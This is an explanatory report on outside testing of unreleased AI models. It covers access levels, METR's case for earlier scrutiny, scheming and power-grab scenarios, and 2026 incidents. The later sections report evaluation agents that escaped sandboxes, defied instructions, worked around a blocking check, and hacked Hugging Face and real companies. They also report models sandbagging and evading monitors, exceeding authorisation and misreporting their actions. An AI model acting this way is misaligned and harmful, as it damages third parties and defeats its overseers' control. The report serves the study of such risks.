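# Testing Unreleased AI Models Inside the Companies That Build Them, and Who Should Do It

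## What is an unreleased internal model, and how can one be tested?

An internal model is an AI model, or a version of one, that exists inside its developer and that the public cannot use. Companies that build large AI models use them before anyone else can. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind use a new model in their own programming, research and operations for weeks or months while they prepare it for customers, and some models never reach customers. A developer's use of a model in its own work is called internal use, or internal deployment. Release, or external deployment, means making the model available outside the developer, whether to everyone or to selected customers.

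Outside organisations test some of these models before release. Two of the best known are METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Critics and companies disagree about whether the tests come early enough, how much the testers should see, and what they may publish.

### The life of a model

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and has publicly described several stages of its development, which makes it a convenient example. Such a model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts. Developers first train it on a huge body of text. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that earned good scores. Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) that OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000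 GPUs, the specialised chips used for this work, in its largest training run to date. During training, developers save copies of the model, called checkpoints. Each one is a working model that somebody could test.

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents other than Astra broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI then paused certain training runs for two weeks, including some of Astra's, to harden its infrastructure, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

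The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the document on tests and safeguards that accompanied the release, lists OpenAI's conditions for the next stage, internal use. OpenAI introduced alignment evaluations (tests of whether a model acts as its developer intends) that could block internal use, and a period of restricted use before staff in general could use Astra as a coding agent. It encrypted the checkpoints and monitored all work in which the model used tools. It also paused workloads that did not yet comply with the new rules, so some Astra work was evidently under way before the rules took effect.

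A developer releases a particular version of a model with particular safeguards, while other versions stay inside the company, so it is a little imprecise to say that "the model" is out. On 1 September OpenAI announced that Astra had reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability in the company's own safety framework, and that a small group of testers would be the first to get access for advanced cybersecurity work. The general release followed two days later. The released version refuses to write proof-of-concept exploits, and OpenAI planned to give vetted security teams a version that refuses fewer legitimate defensive requests, as The Next Web (2026) reported. Similarly, Anthropic (2026) describes Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 as two configurations of one model. On 28 August, six days before Astra's general release, OpenAI restarted a large reinforcement-learning run as part of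 its work on future versions.

Somebody could have tested Astra at any of these stages:

- on a checkpoint during training;
- before the first employees used it;
- during internal use, by examining its real work;
- before selected partners got access;
- on the finished or nearly finished version shortly before general release, which is final-checkpoint testing;
- after release.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* records that companies' safety policies already schedule tests during training and before and after deployment.

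The timing of a test matters because the model keeps changing. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) warn in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that a model may change so much in the last 20 business days before release that the version tested differs from the one customers get. A late test, however, shows little about the earlier versions that staff have been using. Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier Anthropic model, illustrates both problems. Anthropic assessed its alignment in a new 24-hour review before giving staff the first early version on 24 February 2026, but one day was too short to reproduce the long-running, networked work that worried the company. *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, an analysis from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a US think tank, reports that the most concerning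 behaviour appeared only after that review, in monitored internal use, and that nearly all the severe incidents involved versions earlier than the final one. A test of the final version alone would therefore have come after most of those incidents.

### Two meanings of "pre-deployment"

In the field, "pre-deployment testing" usually means testing before the public gets the model. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) uses the phrase in that sense and criticises safety policies that centre on such testing. But *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines internal deployment as making a system available "exclusively for the developing organization". On that definition, internal use is also deployment, so a pre-deployment test has to happen before the developer's own staff start using the model.

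The two meanings of "pre-deployment" can refer to quite different times. According to the *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, Anthropic's staff came to use Mythos Preview "quite broadly" before release, often with more permissions and less human supervision than they had given earlier models. A test just before release would have been pre-deployment in the usual sense, but it would have come weeks after internal use began. Saying "before release" or "before internal use" avoids the confusion. METR recommended that companies check for dangerous capabilities, at a minimum, before widespread internal use.

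*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) defines internal models differently, by the work they do. It counts any model that performs privileged tasks inside a developer, such as doing AI research, producing training data or maintaining core infrastructure, even if customers can buy the same model. There is good reason to include released models, because one with unusual permissions inside the company can do serious damage there, and a definition based on exclusive access leaves it out. For testing before release, though, exclusive access is what matters, because outsiders can examine at least some version of a model that is on sale but depend entirely on the developer when a model is only available internally.

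### What a test can be about

Testers examine what a model can do, what it tends to do, and whether the safeguards around it work. In one test of capability, OpenAI's experts tested whether Astra could break into a hardened web browser. OpenAI reported that Astra found previously unknown flaws and used them to build an attack that ran commands on the host computer once the browser opened a web page file.

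Tendency, or propensity, is what a model does when nobody has asked it to misbehave. To test it, OpenAI took the hardest tasks from a hacking evaluation and added a "honeypot", an opportunity to attack the surrounding security infrastructure instead of solving the task. Astra never pursued the honeypot, whereas its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 56% of the tests when it ran without its production safeguards.

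The clearest example of testing safeguards comes from inside Anthropic, where David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that monitor and secure the company's internal agents. He found several new vulnerabilities, according to Charnock and colleagues' paper on disclosure. Rein was testing the monitoring around the models, which could fail such a test even if the models themselves behaved well.

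Testing one object reveals little about the others. If a model with its safeguards on refuses to help with a weapon, the tester learns something about the safeguards but almost nothing about the model's knowledge. For this reason, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argued in *Mind the Mitigation Gap* that companies must report test results from both before and after they add safety measures. They found that most companies reported only one or the other. The kinds of evidence also differ in strength. A working exploit proves that a model can write one, but a failed attempt may only reflect poor prompting. Good behaviour in a honeypot is even weaker evidence, because a model may recognise that it is in a test and act accordingly. OpenAI lists this problem, called evaluation awareness, among the limits of its alignment results for Astra.

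So knowing that an outsider has "tested" a model doesn't tell you what the tests covered. When METR (2026) evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 before its release, it ran five tasks to judge how much the model might speed up AI research. It explicitly did not try to assess the model's alignment.

### Levels of access

How much a tester can find out depends on the access the developer gives. In the simplest arrangement, called black-box access, the tester sends queries through an interface and reads the answers. The glossary of *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes this as typical of most current third-party evaluations. It shows how the model responds to the inputs the tester tries, which are a tiny fraction of those possible, and the results vary with the tester's skill at prompting. A bad answer is also hard to interpret, because the model may be unable to do the task, refusing to do it, or performing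 below its ability.

Access to the chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before it answers or acts, helps with that last problem. A tester can sometimes see a model decide there to refuse, notice that it is being tested, or underperform on purpose (sandbagging). OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) gives this as the reason several outside organisations got direct access to GPT-5's reasoning. But a chain of thought that shows nothing wrong is now weaker evidence than it once was. OpenAI found Astra better than its predecessor at controlling its chain of thought and less likely to put incriminating information there. When testers told Astra to sandbag and evade the monitors, it could do so undetected. Because Astra was following instructions in these adversarial tests, they do not establish that it hides anything in ordinary work.

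Developers can train a "helpful-only" version of a model, which answers any request, including harmful ones. Because it doesn't refuse, testers can use it to measure the upper limit of the model's abilities. OpenAI gave biology experts such a version so they could run their own scenarios from start to finish and score how much it would help a novice. Developers can also switch off the separate filters that screen a model's inputs and outputs. Testers can then compare results with and without the filters to work out which layer of protection blocks which requests.

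Fine-tuning means training the model further on data the tester chooses. It can bring out abilities that no prompt elicits, so it gives a more reliable upper limit on the model's abilities than querying even a helpful-only version. It also indicates what someone who stole the weights could get the model to do. Fine-tuning can require more computing infrastructure than most outsiders have. OpenAI did the hostile fine-tuning itself for gpt-oss, a model whose weights it published for anyone to download, and asked outside assessors to review the method and results.

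A deeper level of access includes the model's weights and its activations, the intermediate values it computes on its way to an answer. Charnock and colleagues call this white-box access and expect it to give the most accurate evaluations. A tester can search the activations for internal signs of dishonesty, or alter them and watch what changes, which can uncover behaviour that questions and answers miss. A developer can provide much of this access through a controlled interface or on its own premises, so the tester doesn't need to take the weights away. It is still the riskiest kind of access to the model itself, because a tester who sees the internals is better able to reconstruct the model, and a leak would be very valuable to a competitor.

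All of these levels concern a model that the developer has chosen to hand over. Access to the developer's own systems and staff lets outsiders ask how the company uses its models, with what permissions, what its monitors catch, and which other models exist. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic supplied sensitive internal data, including benchmark scores of unreleased models, and interviews with its researchers, according to a co-founder's statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Through this access, METR learned of models it could not have discovered by querying Claude. Three were models that Anthropic had finished training between July and October and still not released in November, and another had stayed unreleased since 2022, according to The Indian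 Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Embedded assessments, in which outside evaluators work with a developer's internal systems, staff and documents, usually on its premises, depend on this kind of access.

The order is rough, because one evaluator may interview engineers for weeks without ever seeing an activation, while another may have the activations but not know how the company uses the model. The time allowed for testing also varies. Charnock and colleagues judge that testers with three weeks or less usually cannot design new tests, adapt old ones or repeat those that failed. They note that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. METR had ten business days to evaluate Opus 5.5.

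### The first outside tests

Outside testing of this kind began in earnest with GPT-4. METR, then called ARC Evals, tested GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2 in the first half of 2023, before their releases. OpenAI dates its support for independent tests of early checkpoints to the launch of GPT-4. But in 2024 there was no public evidence that METR had had special access to any model since, and Google DeepMind was the only large developer known to have recently shared a model with a specialist evaluator before release. The evaluators of its Gemini 1.0 Ultra got a version with safety training and filters in place, and could not fine-tune it. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with the US government, the first of their kind, to give the US AI Safety Institute access to major new models before and after public release. In 2025 outside groups, some of which could see the model's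 chain of thought, examined GPT-5 for several kinds of risk. In the autumn of 2026 METR completed an eleven-week investigation of research inside Anthropic.

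## Why might a model be dangerous before it is released?

In January 2025, METR argued that a company can endanger the public merely by possessing a powerful AI model or using it in-house, so the usual practice of testing products before they are sold does not suit AI. That practice works for crash-testing cars or checking toys for choking hazards because the buyer bears most of the risk. At the start of 2025, many AI companies' safety policies also focused on testing before release, as did earlier work by outside evaluators, including METR.

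### METR's argument

METR made its case in a short essay. Set out as premises and a conclusion, it runs roughly like this:

1. A test just before release can prevent harms that release would cause, such as customers misusing the model.
2. A powerful model can also do serious harm to the public while only its developer has it. Thieves may steal it, insiders may misuse it, or the model may itself act harmfully during training or internal use.
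3. A test just before release comes too late to prevent these harms, or does little about them.
4. So testing just before release is not enough, and developers must take precautions earlier.

Premise 1 is uncontroversial, and METR calls such testing "likely a necessary measure". For the risks from insiders and from the model's own behaviour, premise 3 depends on timing, because testing a model in the last week before release cannot prevent what an employee did with it two months earlier. Timing hardly matters for theft, since testing a model does not make it harder to steal. Theft is also difficult to undo. A company can end customers' misuse by withdrawing the model, and internal misuse by stopping internal use, but thieves can take the weights as long as the company keeps them.

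The argument depends mostly on the remaining premise, premise 2. A rival state that waits for a release before stealing the model stays months behind, so it has to steal the internal model to catch up, according to AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025). The internal model is a target because of its value. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) says it is probably no easier to steal than a released model, and possibly harder. But *Managing Risks from Internal AI Systems*, by Acharya and Delaney, judges the industry's defences likely insufficient against attackers such as nation-states. AI Frontiers notes that Google described its Gemini 2.5 as aligned with the second of five security levels defined by RAND, a US research institute, of which only the fifth would keep out the world's most elite attackers.

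Insiders can often do more with a model than customers can. Some work with helpful-only versions. Others may be able to rewrite a model's system prompt, the standing instructions that shape all its answers, as Kwon and Casper (2026) note in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*. Stix and colleagues give the example of an employee who tells a model to always act in the employee's own interest.

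A model acting without such instructions could, according to METR, sabotage research, copy its weights to computers outside the company, or persuade or coerce people into supporting it. It could do this more easily inside a developer because of its permissions there. Stix and colleagues distinguish permission to read the company's code and safety research, to write the code that will train the next model, and to run that code without waiting for human review. A customer's chatbot normally has none of these permissions on the developer's systems. In 2025, however, Stix and colleagues had no public evidence of which permissions companies gave their internal models.

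METR compared AI developers to researchers who study dangerous pathogens and must take strict precautions long before anything leaves the laboratory. *AI companies' unmonitored internal AI use poses serious risks* uses the same comparison and contrasts it with a car prototype, which can't hit anyone outside the company's grounds. One reader objected that a test flight would be a closer match, since a plane can damage things on the ground. The author replied that the pathogen comparison also covers the risk of a permanent breach of containment. That seems right, at least for theft and escape, because a copied model can go on being used, unlike a crashed plane, which does its damage once.

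METR recommended putting more emphasis on other measures than on adding tests before release. It said developers should forecast what a model will be able to do, avoid building one that their safeguards can't handle, test for dangerous capabilities earlier, secure the weights, and monitor internal use. They should also publish how they make these decisions, with much stronger protection for whistleblowers, so that outsiders can tell whether developers do what they said they would. METR thought secrecy made the risks worse because the public would bear them without knowing or consenting.

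When tests are tied to release, a model that never reaches customers may not be fully tested. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic had an internal "Model 2" in August 2026 that was somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. The company had no plans to release it and had not run the full set of pre-release tests on it.

### Loss of control through automated research

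Stix and colleagues worked out two scenarios in detail. Both start with a developer using its best model to do AI research. In the loss-of-control scenario, the model speeds up the research that produces its successor. The company then uses the successor to do the research, and the cycle repeats.

A small calculation illustrates how much an internal model could speed up AI development. Algorithmic efficiency measures how little computing power a developer needs to train a model to a given level. Suppose it triples every year, so that the same training needs a third of the computing power after twelve months. If efficiency starts at *E*₀, it reaches *E*₀ × 3^*t* after *t* years. If an internal model raises the yearly factor from 3 to 9, efficiency instead reaches *E*₀ × 9^*t*. The company then matches a year of the old progress when 9^*t* = 3, which gives *t* = ½, or six months.

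Stix and colleagues describe this as tripling the rate of progress, which is a little misleading. They triple the yearly growth factor from 3 to 9, but because growth compounds, that only doubles the speed (9 is 3²). If the speed tripled, the factor would be 27 and a year's progress would take four months. Either way, the calculation shows only what would follow from an assumed speed-up. How much models really accelerate AI research has to be measured.

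Fast progress is a danger because checking a model takes time. If a better model is ready every few weeks, a company that wants to stay ahead has a reason to start using each one before anyone has examined it properly, and outsiders would have little warning.

The scenario becomes worse if one of these models is "scheming", which Stix and colleagues define as covertly and strategically pursuing goals its developers did not intend. They imagine a model with the broad task of improving AI research:

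- It does well at first, perhaps cutting the cost of training to a third, and its developers reward it with harder work, more computing power and less supervision.
- It then meets obstacles, such as ethics reviews, legal checks and people who want to change its goal. Working around them helps it finish its tasks.
- Training strengthens whatever led to success, including the workarounds. Gaining resources and avoiding oversight become lasting habits.
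- The model hides these habits, because its developers would stop it if they knew. Meanwhile it gains influence over data centres, monitoring systems and the training of its successors.
- By the time anyone notices, copies of it run throughout the company and the developers may be unable to take back control.

None of this requires malice, because almost any ambitious goal gives a model some use for resources and some reason to avoid being switched off, an idea known as instrumental convergence. But the scenario requires a long run of failures: training has to produce the wrong goal, the model has to conceal it for a long time, and the company has to keep extending the model's permissions while the monitoring misses everything. In April 2025, the only evidence Stix and colleagues could cite was some incompetent scheming in controlled settings. More recently, Astra sandbagged without being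 detected, but it did so on testers' orders, so this is evidence only of the ability to conceal.

### Undetected concentration of power

The other scenario could happen even if the model obeys the company. It begins with the same rapid progress, achieved almost entirely through better software. The company therefore builds no conspicuous new data centres, and governments that track hardware see nothing unusual. The company soon has the equivalent of a huge expert workforce that works around the clock and never goes on strike. It could outcompete human-run firms in almost any industry it entered, faster than regulators could investigate.

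Stix and colleagues then suppose that one executive and a few trusted researchers have unrestricted access to the newest model. They may plan to abuse it from the start, or start with harmless uses and drift into abuse. They use it to find people's psychological weaknesses, write persuasive messages and run complicated schemes. Such schemes ordinarily need many accomplices, any of whom might refuse or expose the plan, but here the model does the accomplices' work. If the armed forces have come to rely on AI, the group might seize the government by hacking automated weapons or exploiting loyalties hidden in the systems that control them.

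An alignment test might expose a model's hidden loyalty, but it would not necessarily reveal the danger of a coup. A model that faithfully does what its authorised users ask could pass the test and still help them carry one out. The danger depends on who may use the model, what they may use it for, and who outside the company knows about it.

The coup scenario depends on companies keeping their best models to themselves. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports that of 20 participants who clearly addressed the question, half expected companies to keep models capable of AI research internal, while a fifth expected public release. One suggested that a company would sell smaller models trained on the large one's outputs. Participants also said that the need for revenue, leaks by insiders, and a culture of boasting would make it harder to keep models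 internal. Twenty opinions are weak evidence, and a coup would require much more than a private model. The coup scenario is the most speculative part of the case for early scrutiny.

### Is the most capable model the most dangerous?

METR's claim often appears alongside a stronger one, that the most dangerous models are those companies keep internal. AI Frontiers expects companies to keep their most capable systems internal and calls these systems "the ones that pose the biggest risks to society". *Closing the AI Security Gap* is more careful and says that the most capable and potentially dangerous models "likely" operate out of public view. Delaney and colleagues say only that the risks from internal models are distinct from, and "sometimes greater than", those from released ones.

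METR's argument requires only that a model can do serious harm before release. The stronger claim, which the argument doesn't need, compares the internal model with the released one, and capability is only part of that comparison. Delaney and colleagues break internal risk down into means, motive and opportunity. A slightly finer breakdown multiplies five factors: the number of harmful attempts, which grows with the number of people and agents that have access; the share of attempts the model is capable of carrying out; the share for which it has the necessary permissions; the share that get past the safeguards; and the size of the harm when an attempt succeeds.

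All numbers in the following example are invented. It assumes that one in 10,000 people or agents attempts something seriously harmful each year, and that this rate is the same inside and outside the company.

| | Internal model | Released model |
|---|---|---|
| People and agents with access | 20,000 | 10,000,000 |
| Harmful attempts per year | 2 | 1,000 |
| Capability: share the model could carry out | 50% | 20% |
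| Permissions: share of those with the access they need | 50% | 10% |
| Safeguards: share of those that get through | 50% | 10% |
| Harm per success, in arbitrary units | 200 | 10 |
| **Expected harm per year** | **50** | **20** |

In this example, the internal model carries more risk, although 500 times as many people and agents use the released one. But suppose someone publishes a reliable way around the released model's filters, and the share of attempts that get through rises from 10% to 40%. The released model's expected harm then rises from 20 to 80, making it the more dangerous of the two. The models are equally dangerous when 25% of attempts get through. A fairly ordinary safeguard failure is therefore enough to reverse the ranking, even if neither model's capabilities change.

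In reality, the factors are also less independent than this multiplication implies. A more capable model may be better at evading safeguards and may do more damage when it succeeds. People who misuse a model mostly act separately, whereas thousands of agents running on one model share its flaws and could all go wrong at once. Multiplication gives only the average harm, which doesn't show the risk of many simultaneous failures. The example also leaves out theft, which requires no authorised use.

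Finally, the table compares two different models. When a company releases a model it has been using internally, its staff normally keep using it, so release adds risks from customers to the existing internal risks. For a single model, total risk may well be higher after release than before. The stronger claim is therefore only sometimes true, and we can't tell when from capability alone.

### Objections to early scrutiny

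**Release exposes a model to far more misusers.** This is true, and the record of misuse reflects it. The case studies in Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026), which run from December 2025 to August 2026, involve Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, the model lines it sells to the public. They are selected cases that the company caught, so we can't infer from them how common misuse by insiders is. The objection is a good reason to test before release, as METR accepts, but it doesn't refute premise 2. Kwon and Casper add that how a company uses its best model internally today helps determine which models customers get later, and when.

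**Companies vet and monitor their staff.** A developer knows who its employees are and can dismiss or prosecute them, so harmful attempts should be much less frequent inside the company than outside. But "inside" can include many people whom the company did not vet itself. The Next Web reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters against biological weapons did not run on the platforms it uses to collect human feedback on its models. About 50,000 people had access, and outside vendors had vetted them, often poorly. The setting that switched off the filters also switched off the logging that would have sent suspicious exchanges to reviewers. When Anthropic later searched the raw transcripts, it found no clearly concerning misuse. This supports the view that insiders rarely intend harm, but the incident also shows that a company can lack a safeguard for eleven months without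 knowing it. Anthropic concluded that other, similar problems were now more likely.

Monitoring has improved from an uneven start. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic listed automatic reviews of how staff used its coding agent and of proposed code changes. By the end of August it had extended such reviews to most other internal work by its most advanced agents, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. These "offline" reviews examine actions after they have happened, so they may catch a pattern of sabotage but cannot stop a single fast theft. Apollo Research's *Misaligned AI as a new insider risk* argues that a model with privileged access and the ability to act against its organisation's wishes poses an insider risk indistinguishable in practice from a human one. However, a background check cannot screen a model.

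Using a model internally helps a company find its faults early. After incidents with a model built for long-running work, OpenAI paused internal use and turned the incidents into new evaluations. It also changed its monitoring to judge whole sequences of actions, because it had seen that each step could look acceptable while the sequence led to something nobody would have approved. A short test would probably have missed that problem. AI Frontiers also argues that defenders could use the period before release to find and fix software flaws before attackers get the same tools.

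The drawback of learning this way is that something has to go wrong first. That is tolerable if the company can undo the damage, which is a reason to start with few permissions and add more as evidence comes in. Early tests need the same caution. The break-in at Hugging Face began in an evaluation. Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research and a co-author of Stix and colleagues' report, wrote that a smart misaligned model would already cause harm during training or internal evaluations, as quoted in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026).

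**Outside testing creates new leaks and delays.** Each additional organisation with access gives attackers another way in. According to Compare the Cloud's *RUSI report finds AI safety evaluations riddled with security gaps*, the British defence think tank RUSI found that attackers could use even low-level access for reconnaissance, and that someone able to alter a model's internals could corrupt it undetected. METR conceded in 2025 that transparency sometimes reduces security, and that keeping a model's existence secret offers some protection. However, the security risk depends heavily on the kind of access. An outsider who checks whether a company follows its monitoring policy doesn't need a copy of the model's weights.

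Some testers told Axios that they now get days before a release where they once had weeks, so companies currently seem to shorten tests to meet the schedule more often than they delay releases to finish tests. *Beware delaying public deployment*, an essay written about four months after Anthropic's staff first received Mythos Preview, argues that delaying releases could make things worse. It reasons that a model that automates AI research inside a company shapes the goals of its successors, so the decisive step happens internally. If the company delays only the release, internal research continues while the public falls further behind, with less understanding of what is coming and fewer tools to defend itself. The essay tentatively advises against delaying release without also slowing development and internal use.

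The essay acknowledges that early release has real drawbacks. Delay probably reduces misuse in the short term, and early release gives competitors a tool for their own AI research, which the author considers plausibly the biggest drawback. Even so, the essay seriously challenges the view that a longer test before release is automatically safer. It challenges METR's position much less, because the author accepts that the danger begins with internal use. A footnote goes further than METR did, saying that companies should ideally release models before using them for AI research, at least when those models are nearly able to automate it.

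### When the argument holds

METR's argument applies to a model only if several conditions hold. The model must be capable enough to do serious harm, or valuable enough that a thief could do serious harm with it. Before release, it must also have many users, run as an agent with powerful permissions, or have weights that a skilled attacker could reach. The developer must lack good evidence that its internal safeguards work, and the possible harm must reach people outside the company and be hard to reverse. A weak model does not meet these conditions, nor does a strong one that a few people use for two weeks, without tools, on well-secured computers. Little is lost by waiting until just before release to test such models.

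Where the conditions hold, testing a model earlier helps only if someone can act on the result by withholding permissions, restricting access or stopping the training. Early testing helps least against theft, which calls for better security, and against the concentration of power, which calls for limits on who may use the model and for outsiders who know it exists. Supporting the stronger claim that internal models are the most dangerous of all requires comparing models' users, permissions and safeguards as well as their capabilities. Outsiders can do this only if the developer gives them the figures.

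## What have internal models done before release?

In early 2025, METR and Stix and colleagues had to argue mostly from scenarios and controlled experiments. By the autumn of 2026, models in training or under test at OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into other organisations' computers, and at least one had ignored limits that staff set on ordinary work. Nearly everything the public knows about these events comes from the developers.

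### OpenAI's long-running model

In the mildest case, OpenAI paused internal use of its model for long-running work. Around May 2026, the company announced that this model had disproved the unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes what happened when staff began to use the model under monitoring.

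In one task the model entered a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and it found a real improvement. OpenAI had told it to post the result only to the company's Slack, but the model instead followed the contest's instructions, which ask entrants to post on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. Its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, stood in the way. Earlier models had given up at that point, but this one spent an hour looking for a way out and then published its improvement. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other entrants had already seen it, and six later record entries cite it. One of the six came from Opus 4.7, a model made by OpenAI's rival Anthropic.

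In another task, the model tried to recover private solutions that other systems had submitted. An automatic check blocked its first attempt, and the model then worked around the check. It did not hide any of this from the user, and said in its comments that it was circumventing the check.

OpenAI's existing pre-deployment evaluations had missed these failures. After the pause, the company replayed some of the situations with new safeguards and restored limited access. The safeguards caught considerably more misbehaviour than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. That seems a little generous, since one of the misses was a command to kill every process the model had permission to kill on its machine, which did no damage only because it timed out.

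### The attack on Hugging Face

The July attack was far more serious. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, an evaluation of whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. Between 11 and 13 July, agents that should have had no internet access broke into Hugging Face, apparently to find answers to their tasks. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. They also misused a customer's account at a second, unnamed service and broke into an application run by a customer of the cloud company Modal. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data.

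An internal research model did most of this. OpenAI never intended to release it, and only a few staff used it. A version of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model OpenAI sells, also took part, with reduced safeguards. On 19 July, agents running on another internal model gained control of parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. That model belonged to the same family as Astra but had different late-stage training, and OpenAI did not plan to release it either.

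Hugging Face noticed the break-in first and announced it on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected. An alert on 19 July led OpenAI to look at its evaluations, and on 20 July the two companies found that they had been investigating the same stolen credentials. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its role on 21 July.

The company had seen signs of trouble much earlier. In May, agents in training runs began leaving one another notes in a shared software store, and by 26 May some had reached the internet. An internal team observed both. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, but the staff on call advised that the evaluation could continue. On 5 July responders discovered that agents had taken administrator-level control of the store. The responders took the store offline and fixed what they had found. Cyber evaluations resumed on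 7 July, and agents reached the internet again the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that the company had missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

OpenAI later reviewed the training records and found earlier signs of this behavior. Over the runs that contributed to the main model, its agents cheated and probed their surroundings more and more often, and training sometimes rewarded them for it. One agent that was supposed to recreate a hidden program found a way to copy the original and received a positive score. The evaluation made the behavior worse because no model had ever solved 198 of its 898 tasks. Those tasks were 22% of the total but 93% of the ones agents discussed on their improvised message board.

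OpenAI also tested the models in conditions closer to those of its products. With the standing instructions and software that surround ChatGPT, their tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. A test of the product alone could therefore have made the underlying model look far safer than it was in the laboratory.

### Breaches in Anthropic's evaluations

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic began searching its own records for similar events on 23 July. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company stopped all cyber evaluations that day and identified three incidents the next day. The earliest dated from April. The public learned of all three incidents on 30 July.

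All three happened in capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a mock network and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Anthropic told its models that they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the firm that supplied the exercises. So these models did not have to escape from anything to reach the internet.

Two of the three models, Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5, have public versions. It is unclear whether the runs took place before or after customers got access, but Anthropic ran them without the usual filters and monitoring. In four runs, Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target. It took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs, the model eventually identified the system as real in its reasoning but carried on.

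Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that stayed in a public registry for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's credentials to get further into its systems. Early on, the model's reasoning had described doing this on the real internet as "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It then rationalized that the setting was a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026.

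The third model, an internal research model, scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it identified the target as real. In this small sample, the internal model behaved better than the two models with public versions, though Anthropic warns that three isolated incidents are not a controlled comparison. *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (Muncaster, 2026) reported that the company had found a fourth case of unauthorised access by September.

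Models available outside the companies that built them have done similar things in tests run by other organisations. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol took two unsanctioned actions on the open internet during an exercise at the UK AI Security Institute, which acknowledged that its instructions on internet use may have contributed. On 20 October, about 40 agents tried to get into restricted parts of the website of Epoch AI, a research organisation. According to *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*, a Russian blog post on andreyex.ru relaying a BleepingComputer report, Trajectory Labs had given the agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. Trajectory Labs identified the model as Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch AI could not confirm this. Both cases suggest that releasing a model does not make it harmless, though neither is evidence about internal use.

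### The September pause and GPT-6.1 Astra

On 18 August OpenAI announced tighter security for its test environments, but on 20 September an agent in a training run again got around its internet restrictions. Its task was to identify the writer of a blog post from biographical clues, using only a stored copy of the web. When its searches failed, it found a way to reach a public chatbot, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The agent checked the connection by asking for the capital of France, then sent 18 more questions. It included clues from the task in 14 of them and used the other four to ask for ways to reach more of the web.

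OpenAI has reported no harm to anyone from this event. Its monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. But the run did not stop automatically as it should have, and staff were unsure whether to stop it. Someone stopped it about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert. OpenAI published the case on 25 September. It paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had fixed the gap and tested its systems further. It also gave up training the model involved, although the scoring in that run had already penalised this kind of behaviour.

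Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, calls this the first such event OpenAI had reported since the August changes, and takes it as a sign that the changes were not enough. By then OpenAI had also acknowledged dozens of other unauthorised actions by agents under test. Some affected government websites in the United States and Australia, and in some cases agents leaked private images from ChatGPT users. OpenAI's chief executive said the company's review was still going on, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Says Its Models Engaged With US Government Websites* (2026).

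Three days after disclosing the September event, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a successor to Astra planned for October. This was a different model from the one that had contacted the chatbot. In internal tests, GPT-6.1 Astra sometimes went beyond what the user had authorised without asking, and it did not always report its actions accurately. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on these points (quoted in Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). It also did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, but the original report did not identify them, according to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*.

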